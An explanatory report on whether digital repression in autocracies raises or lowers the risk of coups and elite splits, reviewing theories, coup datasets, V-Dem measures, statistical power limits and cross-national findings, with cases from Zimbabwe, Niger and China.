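# Evidence on whether digital repression makes coups and elite splits more or less likely

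## Coups, elite splits and digital repression: the background

Digital repression is the use of digital technology to monitor, censor, deceive or cut off people in order to keep political control. Autocracies, states whose citizens cannot remove their rulers through free and fair elections, have increasingly relied on it over the past two decades. Most research on its effects deals with protest, but autocrats also face threats from the elite, the people inside the regime whose support they need, such as senior officers, party leaders, ministers and security chiefs. Some of these people may try to seize power, and the effects of digital repression on protest do not show whether it makes such attempts more or less likely.

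### The crowd and the elite

Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), distinguishes a dictator's conflict with the population (the problem of authoritarian control) from his conflict with the allies who help him govern (the problem of authoritarian power-sharing). Romania's Nicolae Ceauşescu is the standard example of a ruler who lost to the population. In December 1989, a rally his government had called in Bucharest turned against him, protests spread across the country, the army stopped using force, and within three days he was under arrest. But by Svolik's count, insiders removed more than two-thirds of the autocrats who lost office unconstitutionally between 1946 and 2008. Eschenauer-Engler, in *The Military and Autocratic Regime Crises* (2023), points out, however, that mass protest has become a far more serious threat since the Cold War.

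A dictator's allies remain a danger to him even when the public is not protesting. No court or other independent authority can make him keep a bargain with his generals and ministers, and either side can always use violence to settle a dispute. The allies' only real protection against a ruler who takes more than his share is the threat to replace him.

Digital repression that stops mass protests can easily fail to stop a plot. Protesters have to tell thousands of strangers where and when to meet, so they depend on public channels, which a government can block. Plotters are few, already know one another and can talk in an office or a barracks, so blocking a social network does little to hinder them.

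The same mismatch affects the design of security forces. Greitens, in *Dictators and their Secret Police*, calls it the coercive dilemma. Coup-proofing, meaning measures that make a coup harder to organise or less likely to succeed, favours several rival agencies that recruit from a narrow, trusted group, so that none can act alone. Controlling popular unrest favours one unified agency with informants throughout society. Saddam Hussein's Iraq had overlapping security bodies with no coordinating authority. East Germany had a single secret police agency, the Stasi, which was independent of the other security forces and used intelligence work and violence against political opponents. Greitens argues that a ruler cannot have the best of both designs, and that rivalry among agencies also makes the intelligence they collect less reliable.

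### Coups, splits and purges

A coup attempt is an illegal and overt attempt by people within the state to remove the ruler. This follows the definition in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne 2011), which many later studies adopted. It includes attempts by civilians in government as well as soldiers, with or without bloodshed. It excludes popular uprisings, rebellions, foreign invasions, mutinies that do not threaten the ruler, and "self-coups", in which a sitting leader seizes extra powers. It also excludes plots and rumours, because they are hard to verify and governments sometimes invent them to justify repression. A conspiracy that the ruler's surveillance uncovers before anyone acts therefore does not count as a coup attempt.

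Powell and Thyne count a coup attempt as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, a threshold they admit is somewhat arbitrary. By this rule, the 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev failed because the plotters deposed him for only three days. A more recent attempt failed in Niger on 29 August 2026, when soldiers fought forces loyal to the ruling junta in the capital for several hours. Ben Hammou, in allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026), traces the attempt to frustration among junior officers and frontline troops, who were bearing the burden of a worsening insurgency while the junta's leader concentrated power in himself.

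Coups also differ in how much they change. Chin, Carter and Wright (2021), in *The Varieties of Coups D'état*, separate two kinds:

- A leader-reshuffling coup replaces the ruler but leaves the same elite in power. In Zimbabwe in November 2017 the army removed Robert Mugabe, and Emmerson Mnangagwa took over. Mnangagwa had just lost the vice-presidency in a purge, as Powell and Besaw (2018), in *Elections and Coup Risk in Zimbabwe One Year after the Coup d'État*, note. The ruling party, ZANU-PF, got rid of its leader without giving up power, a pattern that The Monkey Cage's *It's been one year since Zimbabwe toppled Mugabe* (2018) treats as an obstacle to democracy.
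- A regime-change coup also replaces the group from which leaders are drawn. In Libya in 1969 a little-known army captain, Muammar al-Gaddafi, and other low-ranking officers overthrew the monarchy and abolished it.

Plotters' aims tend to vary with their rank. Generals and ministers already profit from the system and may want only to replace the leader. In 1969, Brazil's three military chiefs of staff pushed aside an ailing president, Artur da Costa e Silva, and kept the military regime. A captain has no prospect of succeeding the leader under the existing rules and so has more reason to overturn them.

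Regime collapse is the end of the ruling group's hold on power, by any route. A change of leader alone does not count. Libya's monarchy collapsed in 1969, for example, while ZANU-PF's regime survived Zimbabwe's change of leader in 2017. A study that tracks only regime collapse would therefore record Zimbabwe as stable that year.

An elite split is open or organised conflict within the elite. It can take the form of defections, rival factions or, most violently, a coup attempt. Syria's Baath Party had split into rival factions before 1970, when Hafez al-Asad's faction took power and called the takeover a Corrective Revolution. In a purge, superiors remove members of the elite from their posts, the party or the army. In September 2026, for example, China's leadership expelled two of its most senior generals, Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, from the Communist Party, according to Xinhua's *Zhang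 Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026).

### The tools and their usual targets

Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2020), in *Digital Repression in Autocracies*, define digital repression as the use of new technologies to repress citizens and maintain political control. Governments do mostly use these tools against ordinary citizens. Schlumberger, Edel and colleagues (2023), in *How Authoritarianism Transforms*, take the wider view that dictators want to know what both their societies and their elites are doing and planning. The table below draws on both works.

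| Tool | How it works | Usual target |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Internet providers hand over user data; probes on national cables copy traffic, as in Russia's SORM-3 system; fake websites collect passwords | Internet users in general, then known critics |
| Filtering | Authorities block websites and delete posts or accounts, as with China's "Great Firewall" | The reading public |
| Shutdowns | Authorities cut mobile or all internet access, as in Moscow in summer 2019 and across Iran that November | Protesters, along with everyone else in the area |
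| Disinformation | Bots and official outlets flood the internet with false or distracting stories, a speciality of the Russian government | The public, and the reputation of opponents |
| Targeted spyware | A program such as Pegasus, from the Israeli company NSO Group, copies files from a phone and can switch on its camera and microphone | Named individuals, usually dissidents |
| AI-assisted surveillance | Software recognises faces, reads text in bulk and combines tax, bank, medical and criminal records | Whole populations, in order to find likely dissenters before they act |

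These uses overlap, since governments can use monitoring to choose whom to infect with spyware, and AI can speed up filtering. Governments usually target people such as journalists and dissidents, but they can also choose to put spyware on a general's phone or use records to trace a minister's contacts. A nationwide shutdown, however, is of little use against a handful of officers in the same building.

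### Four routes to coup risk

Digital repression could affect the risk of a coup in four ways. Some would raise the risk and others would lower it, and several may operate in one country at once.

If digital repression keeps people from protesting, it should also make coups less likely, because large protests suggest to potential plotters that the ruler is weak and that others would accept a takeover. Plotters look for such signs because they can lose their careers, their freedom or their lives if a coup fails. In Egypt in 2013 and Sudan in 2019, armies took power amid mass demonstrations. This argument needs separate evidence that digital repression reduces protest and that less protest means fewer coups. It also has little bearing on disputes that begin within the ruling elite.

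The public-information route works through the beliefs of soldiers and officials outside the plot. Eschenauer-Engler argues that plotters need to collect information about the regime's weaknesses before a coup, and that they need to control information once it starts because undecided soldiers join the side they expect to win. In Thailand in March 1977, rebels announced their takeover by radio, but members of the junta appeared in the media to show that they were still in charge, and the coup failed within hours. Tight control of information should therefore make coups rarer and less likely to succeed. This should mainly affect regime-change coups, because outsiders depend on public news while insiders can sound out their colleagues directly. However, if a single institution controls every channel, plotters could take over all of them by capturing it.

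Under the insider-surveillance route, the ruler uses digital tools to monitor the elite. Officers who expect someone to read their messages and track their meetings will find it harder to recruit one another, which should reduce coups of both kinds. Leader-reshuffling coups should be especially vulnerable to this surveillance, because their organisers are close to the ruler. Some monitoring of officials, however, is meant to assess their performance rather than detect disloyalty. Frantz and colleagues give the example of China's government leaving posts about local corruption online so that it can judge how local officials perform.

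Surveillance of the elite may also create a delayed risk for the ruler. Svolik argues that fear of rebellion restrains a dictator from taking power from his allies. If surveillance weakens that threat, it can speed up personalisation, the shift of power from party or army institutions to the ruler himself. Allies who see this happening have a reason to strike while they still can, but a ruler who completes the process may be very safe from his inner circle, as Stalin was. The risk of a coup could therefore rise before it falls. Svolik's argument does not discuss digital tools, so this is an extension of it.

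The rival-weapon route predicts more coups. Any force strong enough to suppress the opposition is also strong enough to act against the regime, which is why the Tunisian president Zine El Abidine Ben Ali kept his army small and poorly equipped. Niger's current ruler, Abdourahamane Tchiani, commanded the presidential guard of Mohamed Bazoum, the elected president he overthrew in 2023. A surveillance system creates a similar problem, because its operator could learn which colleagues are wavering, blackmail a rival, hide a conspiracy from the ruler or feed the ruler false evidence against loyal people.

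Digital tools may concentrate that power in fewer hands. Frantz and colleagues observe that older surveillance required thousands of trained and loyal staff (by one estimate, there was one Stasi spy for every 66 East Germans), whereas a government can now buy a system and train a small group to run it. That saves money and leaves fewer people to keep loyal, but the disloyalty of any one of them matters more. A security chief who can destroy rivals with information from their files also has less need for a coup, so the first visible result might be a purge.

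### Single-party autocracies

In a single-party autocracy such as China or Vietnam, one party controls access to office. It also tries to control the army, following Mao Zedong's principle that the party must always command the gun. China's top military command is the Central Military Commission, whose members include President Xi Jinping. Cases against its members go to the party leadership, and the Politburo approved the commission's reports on Zhang and Liu before the party expelled them. An officer who wants to move against the ruler therefore has to deal with the party hierarchy as well as the military one.

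The other distinctive feature is collective bodies, such as politburos and central committees, which bring the elite together under rules about membership, jurisdiction and procedure. Svolik argues that such rules help the ruler and his allies monitor each other, so misunderstandings are less likely to grow into confrontations and attempts to usurp power are easier to notice. Magaloni, in *Credible Power-Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* (2008), argues that if a party can make the dictator's promise to share power believable, ambitious people have more reason to invest their careers in it and less reason to conspire. Unlike this mutual monitoring, digital surveillance may let the ruler watch his allies without letting them watch him.

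The rules constrain a leader only while his allies have enough power to enforce them, so a politburo can keep meeting long after it has stopped constraining him. Svolik argues that collective leadership constrained Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao but not Mao or Deng Xiaoping, who had more powerful personal followings than their colleagues.

Open coups are rare in these systems, and a leader's removal may not look like one. Leonid Brezhnev replaced Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 through the party's leading bodies. Svolik classes this as a coup because he uses the word for any forced removal by insiders. Under the narrower definition, which requires an illegal and overt attempt, Khrushchev's removal is at best a doubtful case.

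More often, conflict appears as purges, and China in 2026 is the clearest current example. The removal of Zhang and Liu from the state's military commission in August left only Xi and one other active member on a body that once had seven, according to AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026). The party's collective institutions kept functioning, and the *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026) records that 162 full members and 117 alternates met in Beijing from 26 to 29 October. The party elevated the commission's only remaining general to the Politburo, according to ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026). Caixin's list of the session's personnel changes, *五中全会人事调整一览 张升民上将增选为中央政治局委员* (2026), includes 33 people expelled from the party, of whom 24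 were full members of the Central Committee and nine were alternates.

Such numbers are hard to interpret. Xinhua accuses Zhang and Liu of disloyalty and forming "self-serving cliques", but also of taking enormous bribes, and outsiders cannot check any of it. The generals may have been organising against Xi, they may have been corrupt, or Xi may have been strong enough to remove men who might one day have become a threat. A purge could mean that the elite is divided or that the ruler has just brought it under control, and a count of coup attempts would not detect either situation.

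## How coups and digital repression are measured, and how few coups there are to study

A statistical test of any of these routes needs a list of coups and a yearly measure of digital repression in each country. Political scientists have compiled several of each. The lists of coups differ on dozens of events, and the measures of digital repression cover what governments do to the public but almost nothing that rulers do to their own officials. Very few autocratic regimes have fallen to coups since the internet spread, and better data collection would not solve that problem.

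### Lists of coups

Most researchers start from the list that Powell and Thyne maintain. It gives the country and date of each coup attempt and codes it 2 if it succeeded and 1 if it failed. By July 2026 the total since 1950 had passed 490, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026). Powell and Thyne added the attempt in Niger on the day it happened, 29 August 2026, and warned that larger updates in the following weeks would bring "substantial revisions". Because the list changes, two studies that cite it may have used different sets of coups.

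The list does not show who the plotters were or what they wanted. Eschenauer-Engler points out that the Libyan and Brazilian coups of 1969 look the same in such data, because officers led both, both succeeded and both took place in autocracies.

Chin and colleagues' Colpus dataset separates regime-change coups from leader-reshuffling coups. For a successful coup, the main test is whether the regime survived. A new military leader's promise of elections does not by itself make it a regime-change coup. A failed coup has no outcome to examine, so the coder must infer what the plotters would have done with power. This makes the label less certain for failed attempts, which are about half of all coups.

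Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021) present a third source, the Coup Agency and Mechanisms dataset, in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*. They began with Powell and Thyne's events, compared them with another list and searched newspaper archives for more. Their list has 477 coups between 1950 and 2017, close to Powell and Thyne's 475 for those years, but the two lists differ on 71 events. They added 37 events and dropped 34, for example because they could not identify the plotters, because civilians led the attempt or because the soldiers were only mutinying against their commanders. They count a coup as successful only if the plotters hold power for ten days, instead of seven.

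This dataset classifies military coups by whether their leaders already belong to the political elite. Leaders of an elite-officer coup do, for example as defence minister, chief of staff or a member of a ruling junta. Any other military coup is a combat-officer coup, whatever the leaders' rank. Gamal Abdel Nasser was a colonel both when he led the overthrow of Egypt's monarchy in 1952 and when he pushed aside General Naguib in 1954. Albrecht and colleagues class the 1952 coup as a combat-officer coup and the 1954 coup as an elite-officer coup, because by 1954 Nasser sat in the junta.

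Elite officers succeeded in 76 percent of their coup attempts and combat officers in only 29 percent, so the distinction between them is meaningful. It cannot replace the one in Colpus, however, because elite officers sometimes change the regime as well as the leader. Albrecht and colleagues find that a switch from one autocratic regime to another becomes more than ten times as likely after an elite-officer coup.

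The largest collection is the Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, with 1,161 events between 1945 and early 2026. These include 472 successful coups, 408 failed ones, and 281 conspiracies that never became attempts. Even a collection this large can miss many events. The Cline Center added 67 events in one update, 47 of which it had found by examining Colpus.

The 281 conspiracies are only the ones that became public. A government that foils a plot can usually choose whether to announce it, and a ruler may prefer to retire the officers quietly. If surveillance works, a plot that would once have ended as a failed coup ends in an unexplained arrest or retirement. The number of coup attempts really does fall, but this doesn't show that the elite has become more loyal, because just as many officers may be plotting as before.

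The Autocratic Regimes dataset, by Geddes, Wright and Frantz, uses the regime as its unit and records when each one began and ended and how it fell. The original version ran from 1946 to 2010, and Frantz and colleagues extended it to 2017. The dataset excludes countries with very small populations, such as Brunei, and countries where the state has lost control of most of its territory in a civil war. Studies of "regime survival" that use these data leave out leader-reshuffling coups, so they miss many of the coups a ruler has most reason to fear.

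### Measures of digital repression

The main source on digital repression is the Digital Society Project, part of Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a large research project that collects expert ratings of political systems. Specialists on each country answer a set of questions for each year, and a statistical model turns their answers into scores. Frantz and colleagues combined six of the questions into an index:

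- how thoroughly the government monitors political content on social media
- how far it deletes or filters political posts
- how often it shuts down social media platforms
- how often it shuts down the internet
- how often it blocks political information by filtering websites
- how widely people use social media that the government or its agents control

Only the first question is about surveillance, and it concerns social media posts. None of the questions covers tapping ministers' phones, tracking officers' movements or reading party officials' messages, so a government could do all of these without changing its score.

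The six items are highly consistent with each other, with a reliability score (Cronbach's alpha) of 0.94, where 1 would be perfect consistency. That may partly reflect the experts' general impression of each government. The index correlates only weakly with outside evidence, at 0.20 and 0.25 for two independent counts of internet shutdowns and 0.17 for the OpenNet Initiative's ratings of political filtering. The two shutdown counts also correlate weakly with each other, at 0.24. Frantz and colleagues suggest that the counts include many local shutdowns, such as those in Kashmir, while V-Dem's experts consider the whole country. This is plausible, but it doesn't settle which measure a study of coups should use.

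The index also gives crude methods a lot of weight. South Sudan's average score is higher than China's, although China's system is far more advanced. (The averages cover different years, since South Sudan became independent only in 2011.) A poor government can score highly by cutting off the internet, which costs little and requires no surveillance capacity. Frantz and colleagues measure technical capacity separately for this reason.

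Hindsight can also distort the scores. Experts lowered Tunisia's scores sharply for 2011, the year protesters toppled Ben Ali, because they took into account what happened after he fell. A researcher who compared repression and regime collapse in the same year would wrongly conclude that low repression had preceded the collapse. Frantz and colleagues therefore use the previous year's score, which pairs Tunisia's collapse in 2011 with its repression in 2010. This does not remove all hindsight, because the project released its first data in 2019, with scores going back to 2000, so experts rating Tunisia for 2010 already knew that Ben Ali had fallen. If experts tend to remember fallen regimes as having been lax, the index will overstate how much digital repression protected regimes.

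Finally, many regimes' scores barely changed between 2000 and 2017. This limits within-country estimates, which compare a country with itself over time to remove the effect of fixed differences between countries. A country whose score stays the same adds little information to these estimates.

For AI specifically, the usual source is the AI and Big Data Global Surveillance Index, which Steven Feldstein compiled at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Its 2022 edition covers 179 countries and draws on sources from 2012 to 2022, mostly from 2017 onwards. Each country has a single entry, rather than one per year, listing the kinds of technology in use, such as facial recognition or "smart city" systems. Researchers therefore cannot tell from the index whether coup risk changed after a government acquired them. The index also records only whether a technology is present, not how intensively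 the government uses it or against whom.

### Data on elite splits

Data on purges and defections, which could fill the gap left by coup lists, are patchy. Jun Koga Sudduth's data on purges of senior officers stop in the early 2000s, before most governments had substantial digital tools. WhoGov, a dataset of cabinet members, is more recent and covers most countries, but it records only who held each post every July, not why anyone left, so a minister who retired because of ill health looks the same as one the ruler forced out.

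Defections are easiest to count where a politician can leave the ruling party and stand for another. China and Vietnam have no opposition party to join. An official there who has lost faith in the leader will usually keep quiet, and outsiders may find out only after an arrest.

Geddes, Wright and Frantz measure personalisation with a score built from eight questions, including whether the ruler personally controls the security apparatus and whether the party's executive committee merely approves his decisions. Another question is whether the ruler has imprisoned or killed officers without a fair trial, so using the full score to explain purges is partly circular. The original series ends in 2010.

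V-Party, V-Dem's dataset on political parties, has an internal cohesion item in which experts rate how much a party's elites disagree over strategy. It is the closest thing to a direct measure of an elite split. But the experts rate parties at elections, which may be five years apart, and they can only rate disagreement that outsiders have noticed, so a party whose leaders hide their disputes well would look united.

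### One coup in ten datasets

How an event is recorded can depend heavily on which source is used, as Zimbabwe in 2017 shows. On 15 November the army took control of the capital, Harare, and detained Robert Mugabe, according to World Politics Review's *Zimbabwe’s Military Pushes Mugabe Aside* (2017). Mugabe had sacked Mnangagwa a week earlier, and many observers thought he did so to clear the way for his wife, Grace. The event would appear as follows under each source's rules.

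| Source | Zimbabwe, November 2017 |
|---|---|
| Powell and Thyne | Successful coup (code 2) |
| Colpus (Chin and colleagues) | Successful leader-reshuffling coup |
| Coup Agency and Mechanisms (Albrecht and colleagues) | Successful elite-officer coup, since the commander of the armed forces led it |
| Cline Center | Successful ("realized") coup |
| Autocratic Regimes data (Frantz and colleagues) | No event: the regime that began in 1980 continues |
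| Digital Society Project | Scores for 2016 and 2017 on social media and the internet, with nothing on surveillance of the army |
| AI and Big Data Global Surveillance Index | One entry for the country, with no score for 2017 |
| Personalisation scores | No score, because the original series ends in 2010 |
| V-Party | Ratings of ZANU-PF for the 2013 and 2018 elections, but not for 2017 |
| WhoGov | Mnangagwa is vice-president in July 2017 and president in July 2018, so his sacking does not appear |

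The four coup lists agree that there was a coup against Mugabe, but data on what might explain it are harder to find. The quarrel over who should succeed him was an elite split by any definition, yet it happened in a gap between the periods covered by the sources that might have recorded it. None of those sources shows whether Mugabe's agents were watching the generals.

Niger's failed coup of August 2026 is harder to classify because the government called it a mutiny. Premium Times' *Niger* (2026) reports that soldiers left the front, seized several positions, including the international airport, and tried to break into the presidential palace grounds. The government later blamed France, which called the accusation "pure fiction". Powell and Thyne list the event as a coup attempt. Albrecht and colleagues exclude mutinies, so a coder following their rules would have to decide whether the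 soldiers meant to take power, and the attack on the palace suggests that they did. A 2025 revolt at Niger's Termit garrison is easier to classify because the soldiers made no bid for the presidency. Ben Hammou recounts in allAfrica that they rebelled over living conditions and supplies and detained the senior officers who flew in to negotiate.

Cases like this could bias every study of digital repression and coups. Coders depend heavily on press reports, and a government that tightly controls information can more easily hide a failed coup or pass it off as a mutiny. The most repressive governments would then have fewer coups on record even if digital repression did nothing to prevent them. The bias should be small for successful coups, since a change of ruler is hard to hide for long.

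### The decline of coups and their partial return

Coups were once the greatest threat to autocratic regimes. Frantz and colleagues count 198 such regimes that fell between 1946 and 2000, of which coups ended about a third and protests 16 percent. Between 2001 and 2017, coups ended only about 9 percent of the regimes that fell, while protests ended 23 percent, the same share as elections. These figures leave out coups that replaced the leader but kept the regime, such as Mugabe's removal, so they overstate how safe individual rulers had become.

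There were never more than two successful coups a year between 2015 and 2020, but there were five in 2021, the most since 1999, according to Axios' *Coups are making a comeback*. Writing in allAfrica in December 2025, Ben Hammou and Powell counted 11 successful and five failed coups in Africa since 2020. Adding Myanmar's coup of February 2021 and Niger's failed one of August 2026 brings the total to at least 12 successful and six failed coups. The true total may be higher because this count leaves out failed attempts outside Africa.

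Some of these events don't help answer the question about autocracies because they removed elected leaders, as in Niger in 2023. Mali and Burkina Faso account for two successful coups each, and two coups in one country within a couple of years are not independent evidence, because the first often makes the second more likely.

Coups in different countries may not be independent either. Most cross-national research finds little firm evidence that coups spread, but Ben Hammou and Powell argue that researchers look for imitation over too short a period. Egypt's Free Officers took power in 1952, and their first successful imitators in the region, in Iraq, followed only in 1958. Rulers also learn from foreign coups. Between 1955 and 1969, Jordan and Saudi Arabia uncovered several plots inspired by Egypt's example. Today, a coup in a neighbouring country might inspire plotters and also prompt the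 ruler to buy surveillance tools. Surveillance and coup attempts would then rise together, and a careless analyst would conclude that the surveillance caused the attempts.

### How large an effect could the data reveal?

Suppose that a researcher divides autocracies into two equal groups, one with high digital repression and one with low, and compares how often coups occur in each. The hazard ratio is the risk in the first group divided by the risk in the second, so a ratio of 0.5 means that digital repression halves the risk. A standard formula gives the number of events the researcher needs:

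events needed = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln hazard ratio)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5 percent standard for statistical significance. The 0.84 gives the study an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, and the 4 comes from assuming equal groups. For a hazard ratio of 0.5, the natural logarithm is −0.69 and its square is 0.48, so the researcher needs 4 × 7.84 / 0.48, or about 65 events. The study's statistical power depends on the number of coups, so adding thousands of peaceful country-years (one country observed for one year) does little to help.

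Frantz and colleagues' sample for 2001–2017 contains 41 regime collapses, excluding those caused by foreign invasion. If coups caused 9 percent of them, that is about four. Albrecht and colleagues' data contain 54 coup attempts between 2000 and 2017, 36 by combat officers and 18 by elite officers. These include attempts against democracies, so the number for autocracies is lower. The table applies the formula to each count.

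| Events | Number | Smallest cut in risk with an 80 percent chance of detection | Chance of detecting a halving of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regime collapses of all kinds, 2001–2017 | 41 | 58 percent | 60 percent |
| Coup attempts, 2000–2017 | 54 | 53 percent | 72 percent |
| Attempts by combat officers | 36 | 61 percent | 55 percent |
| Attempts by elite officers | 18 | 73 percent | 31 percent |
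| Regime collapses by coup, 2001–2017 | about 4 | 94 percent | 10 percent |

The last row overstates what the sample can detect, because the formula is an approximation that is inaccurate with so few events. If digital repression made no difference, each of the four coups would be equally likely to occur in either group, and all four would occur in the same group one time in eight. Even that result, the most lopsided possible, would not meet the 5 percent standard. An analysis of this kind therefore could not establish an effect on regime-ending coups from that sample, however strong the effect.

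Coup attempts give researchers a better chance of detecting an effect, but only one so large that it would be remarkable in politics. If digital repression cut the risk by a quarter, which would still matter a lot to a ruler, a researcher would need about 379 events to detect it. That is nearly four-fifths of all the coups that Albrecht and colleagues found between 1950 and 2017, most of which happened before governments had any digital tools.

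Real studies need more events than the formula gives. If only a fifth of the observations had high digital repression, detecting a halving of risk would take 102 events instead of 65. Researchers also need to separate digital repression from a government's general technical ability. The correlation between the two is 0.42 in Frantz and colleagues' data, and adjusting for it raises the number of events needed from 65 to about 79. Within-country estimates need even more events because they discard all the differences between countries.

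A study that finds no significant effect may have had too few coups to detect one, so it is weak evidence that digital repression makes no difference. A significant result can exaggerate the effect. With 41 events, an estimate is significant only if it shows a cut in risk of at least 46 percent, so if the true cut were 25 percent, any study that detected it would overstate it by nearly a factor of two.

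The calculation cannot be done for single-party autocracies alone. The communist regimes in China, Vietnam, Laos, Cuba and North Korea all survived from 2001 to 2017 with no known open coup attempt, which gives 85 country-years without an event. This is weak evidence of unusual stability, because regime-ending coups were so rare everywhere that five average autocracies would have been expected to suffer only 0.3 of them over the same period. At the average rate, these five countries would take about 3,500 years to reach the 65 events needed for the formula. A broader definition of single-party rule would include Zimbabwe under ZANU-PF, which adds one leader-reshuffling coup.

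## Cross-national studies of digital repression and regime survival

Coups are too rare for most statistical analyses, so researchers who compare many countries have mostly studied protests, regime collapses and the departure of individual rulers, which are more common. The most comprehensive of these studies is the 2020 working paper in which Frantz and colleagues introduced their index of digital repression. It provides good evidence that the index is related to protest and state violence, but only weak evidence that it is related to regime collapse.

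### Protest and violence

Frantz and colleagues examined 88 autocratic regimes in 75 countries between 2001 and 2017, pairing each year's protests with the previous year's score on the six-item index. Their models control for the government's technical capacity, how much people use domestic online media, population size, time in power, the time since the last protest and the general rise in protests over the period.

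At least one protest took place in 58 percent of country-years. A one-unit rise in the index lowered the probability of any protest by four to six percentage points and reduced the number of protests by roughly 6 to 10 percent. Over the years, the effect on whether any protest happened weakened, while the effect on the number of protests grew. Governments may have become worse at preventing the first demonstration and better at stopping it from spreading, but the models do not test this.

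A one-unit change in the index is large. Only 18.5 percent of the variation in the index comes from changes within regimes over time, and the rest comes from differences between regimes. A typical change within one regime is therefore about a third of a unit, which would lower the probability of protest by at most two percentage points.

Cambodia is the paper's main example. After a fraudulent election in July 2013, thousands of people demanded a new vote. The government used force. Facebook was also briefly unavailable that August, and the authorities closed internet cafés in one province in December. In 2014 the government set up a "Cyber War Team" to monitor the internet, and in 2015 a new law gave it wide powers over telecoms firms. The number of protests fell from 36 in 2014 to one in 2017. Because the government used force and digital measures over the same period, the case cannot show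 how much either contributed to the decline.

The direction of the protest result is fairly secure, since it holds for five versions of the index and nearly all the statistical methods that Frantz and colleagues tried. The size is less certain, with estimates from their simpler linear models ranging from 13 to 35 points for a one-unit rise. Like the coup lists, the protest data come from news reports and may miss events in heavily censored countries, which would exaggerate the effect.

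Digital repression could replace violence by stopping opponents before the police need to use force, or it could help the police decide whom to arrest. Frantz and colleagues found that when a government's digital repression increased from one year to the next, torture and political killings tended to increase as well. The result held when they excluded civil wars and when they used measures based on Amnesty International and US State Department reports. A rise in digital repression also helped predict more violence the following year, but a rise in violence did not help predict more digital repression. They report that Egypt's government hacked dissidents' phones to read their email and track their movements, and used what it learned to arrest at least 33 opposition figures.

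These measures of violence do not distinguish a general tortured after a purge from a student tortured after a march, so the finding cannot show whether digital tools made life more dangerous for members of the elite.

### Regime collapse

About 560 country-years in the protest models had a protest, whereas the collapse models include only 35 collapses. The total in the paper's main text is 41, but some of those lack data the models need. The models control for technical capacity, online media use, income per head, time trends, the age of the regime, and whether a senior officer or a pre-existing political party leads it.

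Frantz and colleagues first calculated a pooled estimate, which compares regimes with one another as well as over time. A regime scoring one unit higher on digital repression had a yearly risk of collapse about 1.3 percentage points lower. The difference is about a third of the average risk, which was 3.7 percent. Their within-country estimate, which measures what happens when a regime changes its own level of digital repression, was only 0.4 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

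The table gives the results for each statistical method. "Kernel" is a machine-learning method that does not assume straight-line relationships, and "probit" is a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes. The two use different scales, so the last column divides each estimate by its standard error to make them comparable. Values above 1.96 or below -1.96 are usually considered statistically significant.

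| Method | Comparison | Estimate | Standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel | Pooled | −0.0124 | 0.006 | −2.1 |
| Kernel with regime averages | Within-country | −0.0038 | 0.004 | −1.0 |
| Probit | Pooled | −0.17 | 0.16 | −1.1 |
| Probit with random effects | Pooled | −0.21 | 0.24 | −0.9 |
| Probit with regime averages | Within-country | +0.77 | 0.82 | +0.9 |

Only the pooled kernel estimate passes the test for statistical significance, and barely. Frantz and colleagues mark it as significant in their list of results but call it not significant in the accompanying text. They also found no significant effect in a pooled linear model, and they advise caution.

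### Why the two comparisons can disagree

Pooled and within-country comparisons can give different results that are both correct. For example, one autocracy might have a disciplined party and a loyal army, repress heavily online every year and have a 1 percent yearly risk of collapse. Another might have neither, repress little online and have a 6 percent risk. In a pooled comparison, the heavy user of digital repression is much safer. If the second government then buys a filtering system and its risk stays at 6 percent, the within-country estimate is zero, which is also correct because the purchase had no effect.

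The pooled estimate can help an outsider predict which regimes will last, but a ruler deciding whether to buy a filtering system needs the within-country estimate. Researchers can control for some differences between countries, such as whether the regime has a party, but the pooled result could still come from differences they can't measure well, such as the army's loyalty.

The within-country estimate has a different weakness, because rulers are likely to increase digital repression when they feel threatened. The increase then coincides with a higher risk of collapse, so repression that works can look useless or even harmful to the regime. Lagging the index by a year does not solve this if a crisis builds up over several years.

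The within-country result is also too imprecise to rule out a real benefit. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from a cut in risk of about 1.2 points, which is almost as large as the pooled estimate, to an increase of about 0.4. The pooled interval runs from a cut of about 2.4 points to almost zero, so the two results do not contradict each other. Frantz and colleagues conclude that 17 years contain too few collapses to reveal a consistent pattern.

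Two of the control variables have stronger results than digital repression does. Technical capacity, meaning what a government could do online whether or not it does it, goes with a lower risk of collapse in both kernel models. Perhaps the ability to run a cyber agency is a sign of a competent state, and competence keeps regimes in power. Leadership by a pre-existing party goes with a risk about 3.5 points lower, a difference nearly three times the pooled estimate for digital repression. This is the closest the paper comes to a finding about single-party autocracies, since it does not report whether digital repression works differently in them.

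### The coups that regime collapse leaves out

Of the 35 collapses, 26 were transitions to democracy. The other nine led to a new autocracy, as in Guinea after the 2008 coup, or a failed state, as in Libya in 2011. The models therefore mostly test whether digital repression prevents democratisation.

These estimates exclude leader-reshuffling coups, such as Zimbabwe's in 2017, and failed attempts, such as Burundi's in May 2015. They would hardly have changed if digital repression had doubled the number of palace coups or eliminated them.

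In the appendix, the within-country probit links more digital repression to a higher risk of collapse overall but a lower risk of democratic transition, though neither estimate is significant. The change of sign must come from how the two models treat the nine collapses that were not democratic transitions. Digital repression may protect a regime from democrats while doing nothing about rival autocrats, or even helping them, which would matter for coups. But the nine events include both a coup and the disintegration of whole states, so they cannot establish this. Frantz and colleagues also warn that the model for all collapses probably has too many variables for so few events.

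### The magazine version

The same three researchers, Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright, made a bolder case in *How Technology Strengthens Autocracy*, published in *Foreign Affairs* in February 2020, a month before the working paper. There they describe digital autocracies as "far more durable" than both the autocracies that came before these tools and current ones that make less use of technology. In the working paper's appendix, they conclude that their main collapse models "offer little support for the expectation that digital repression stabilizes autocracies".

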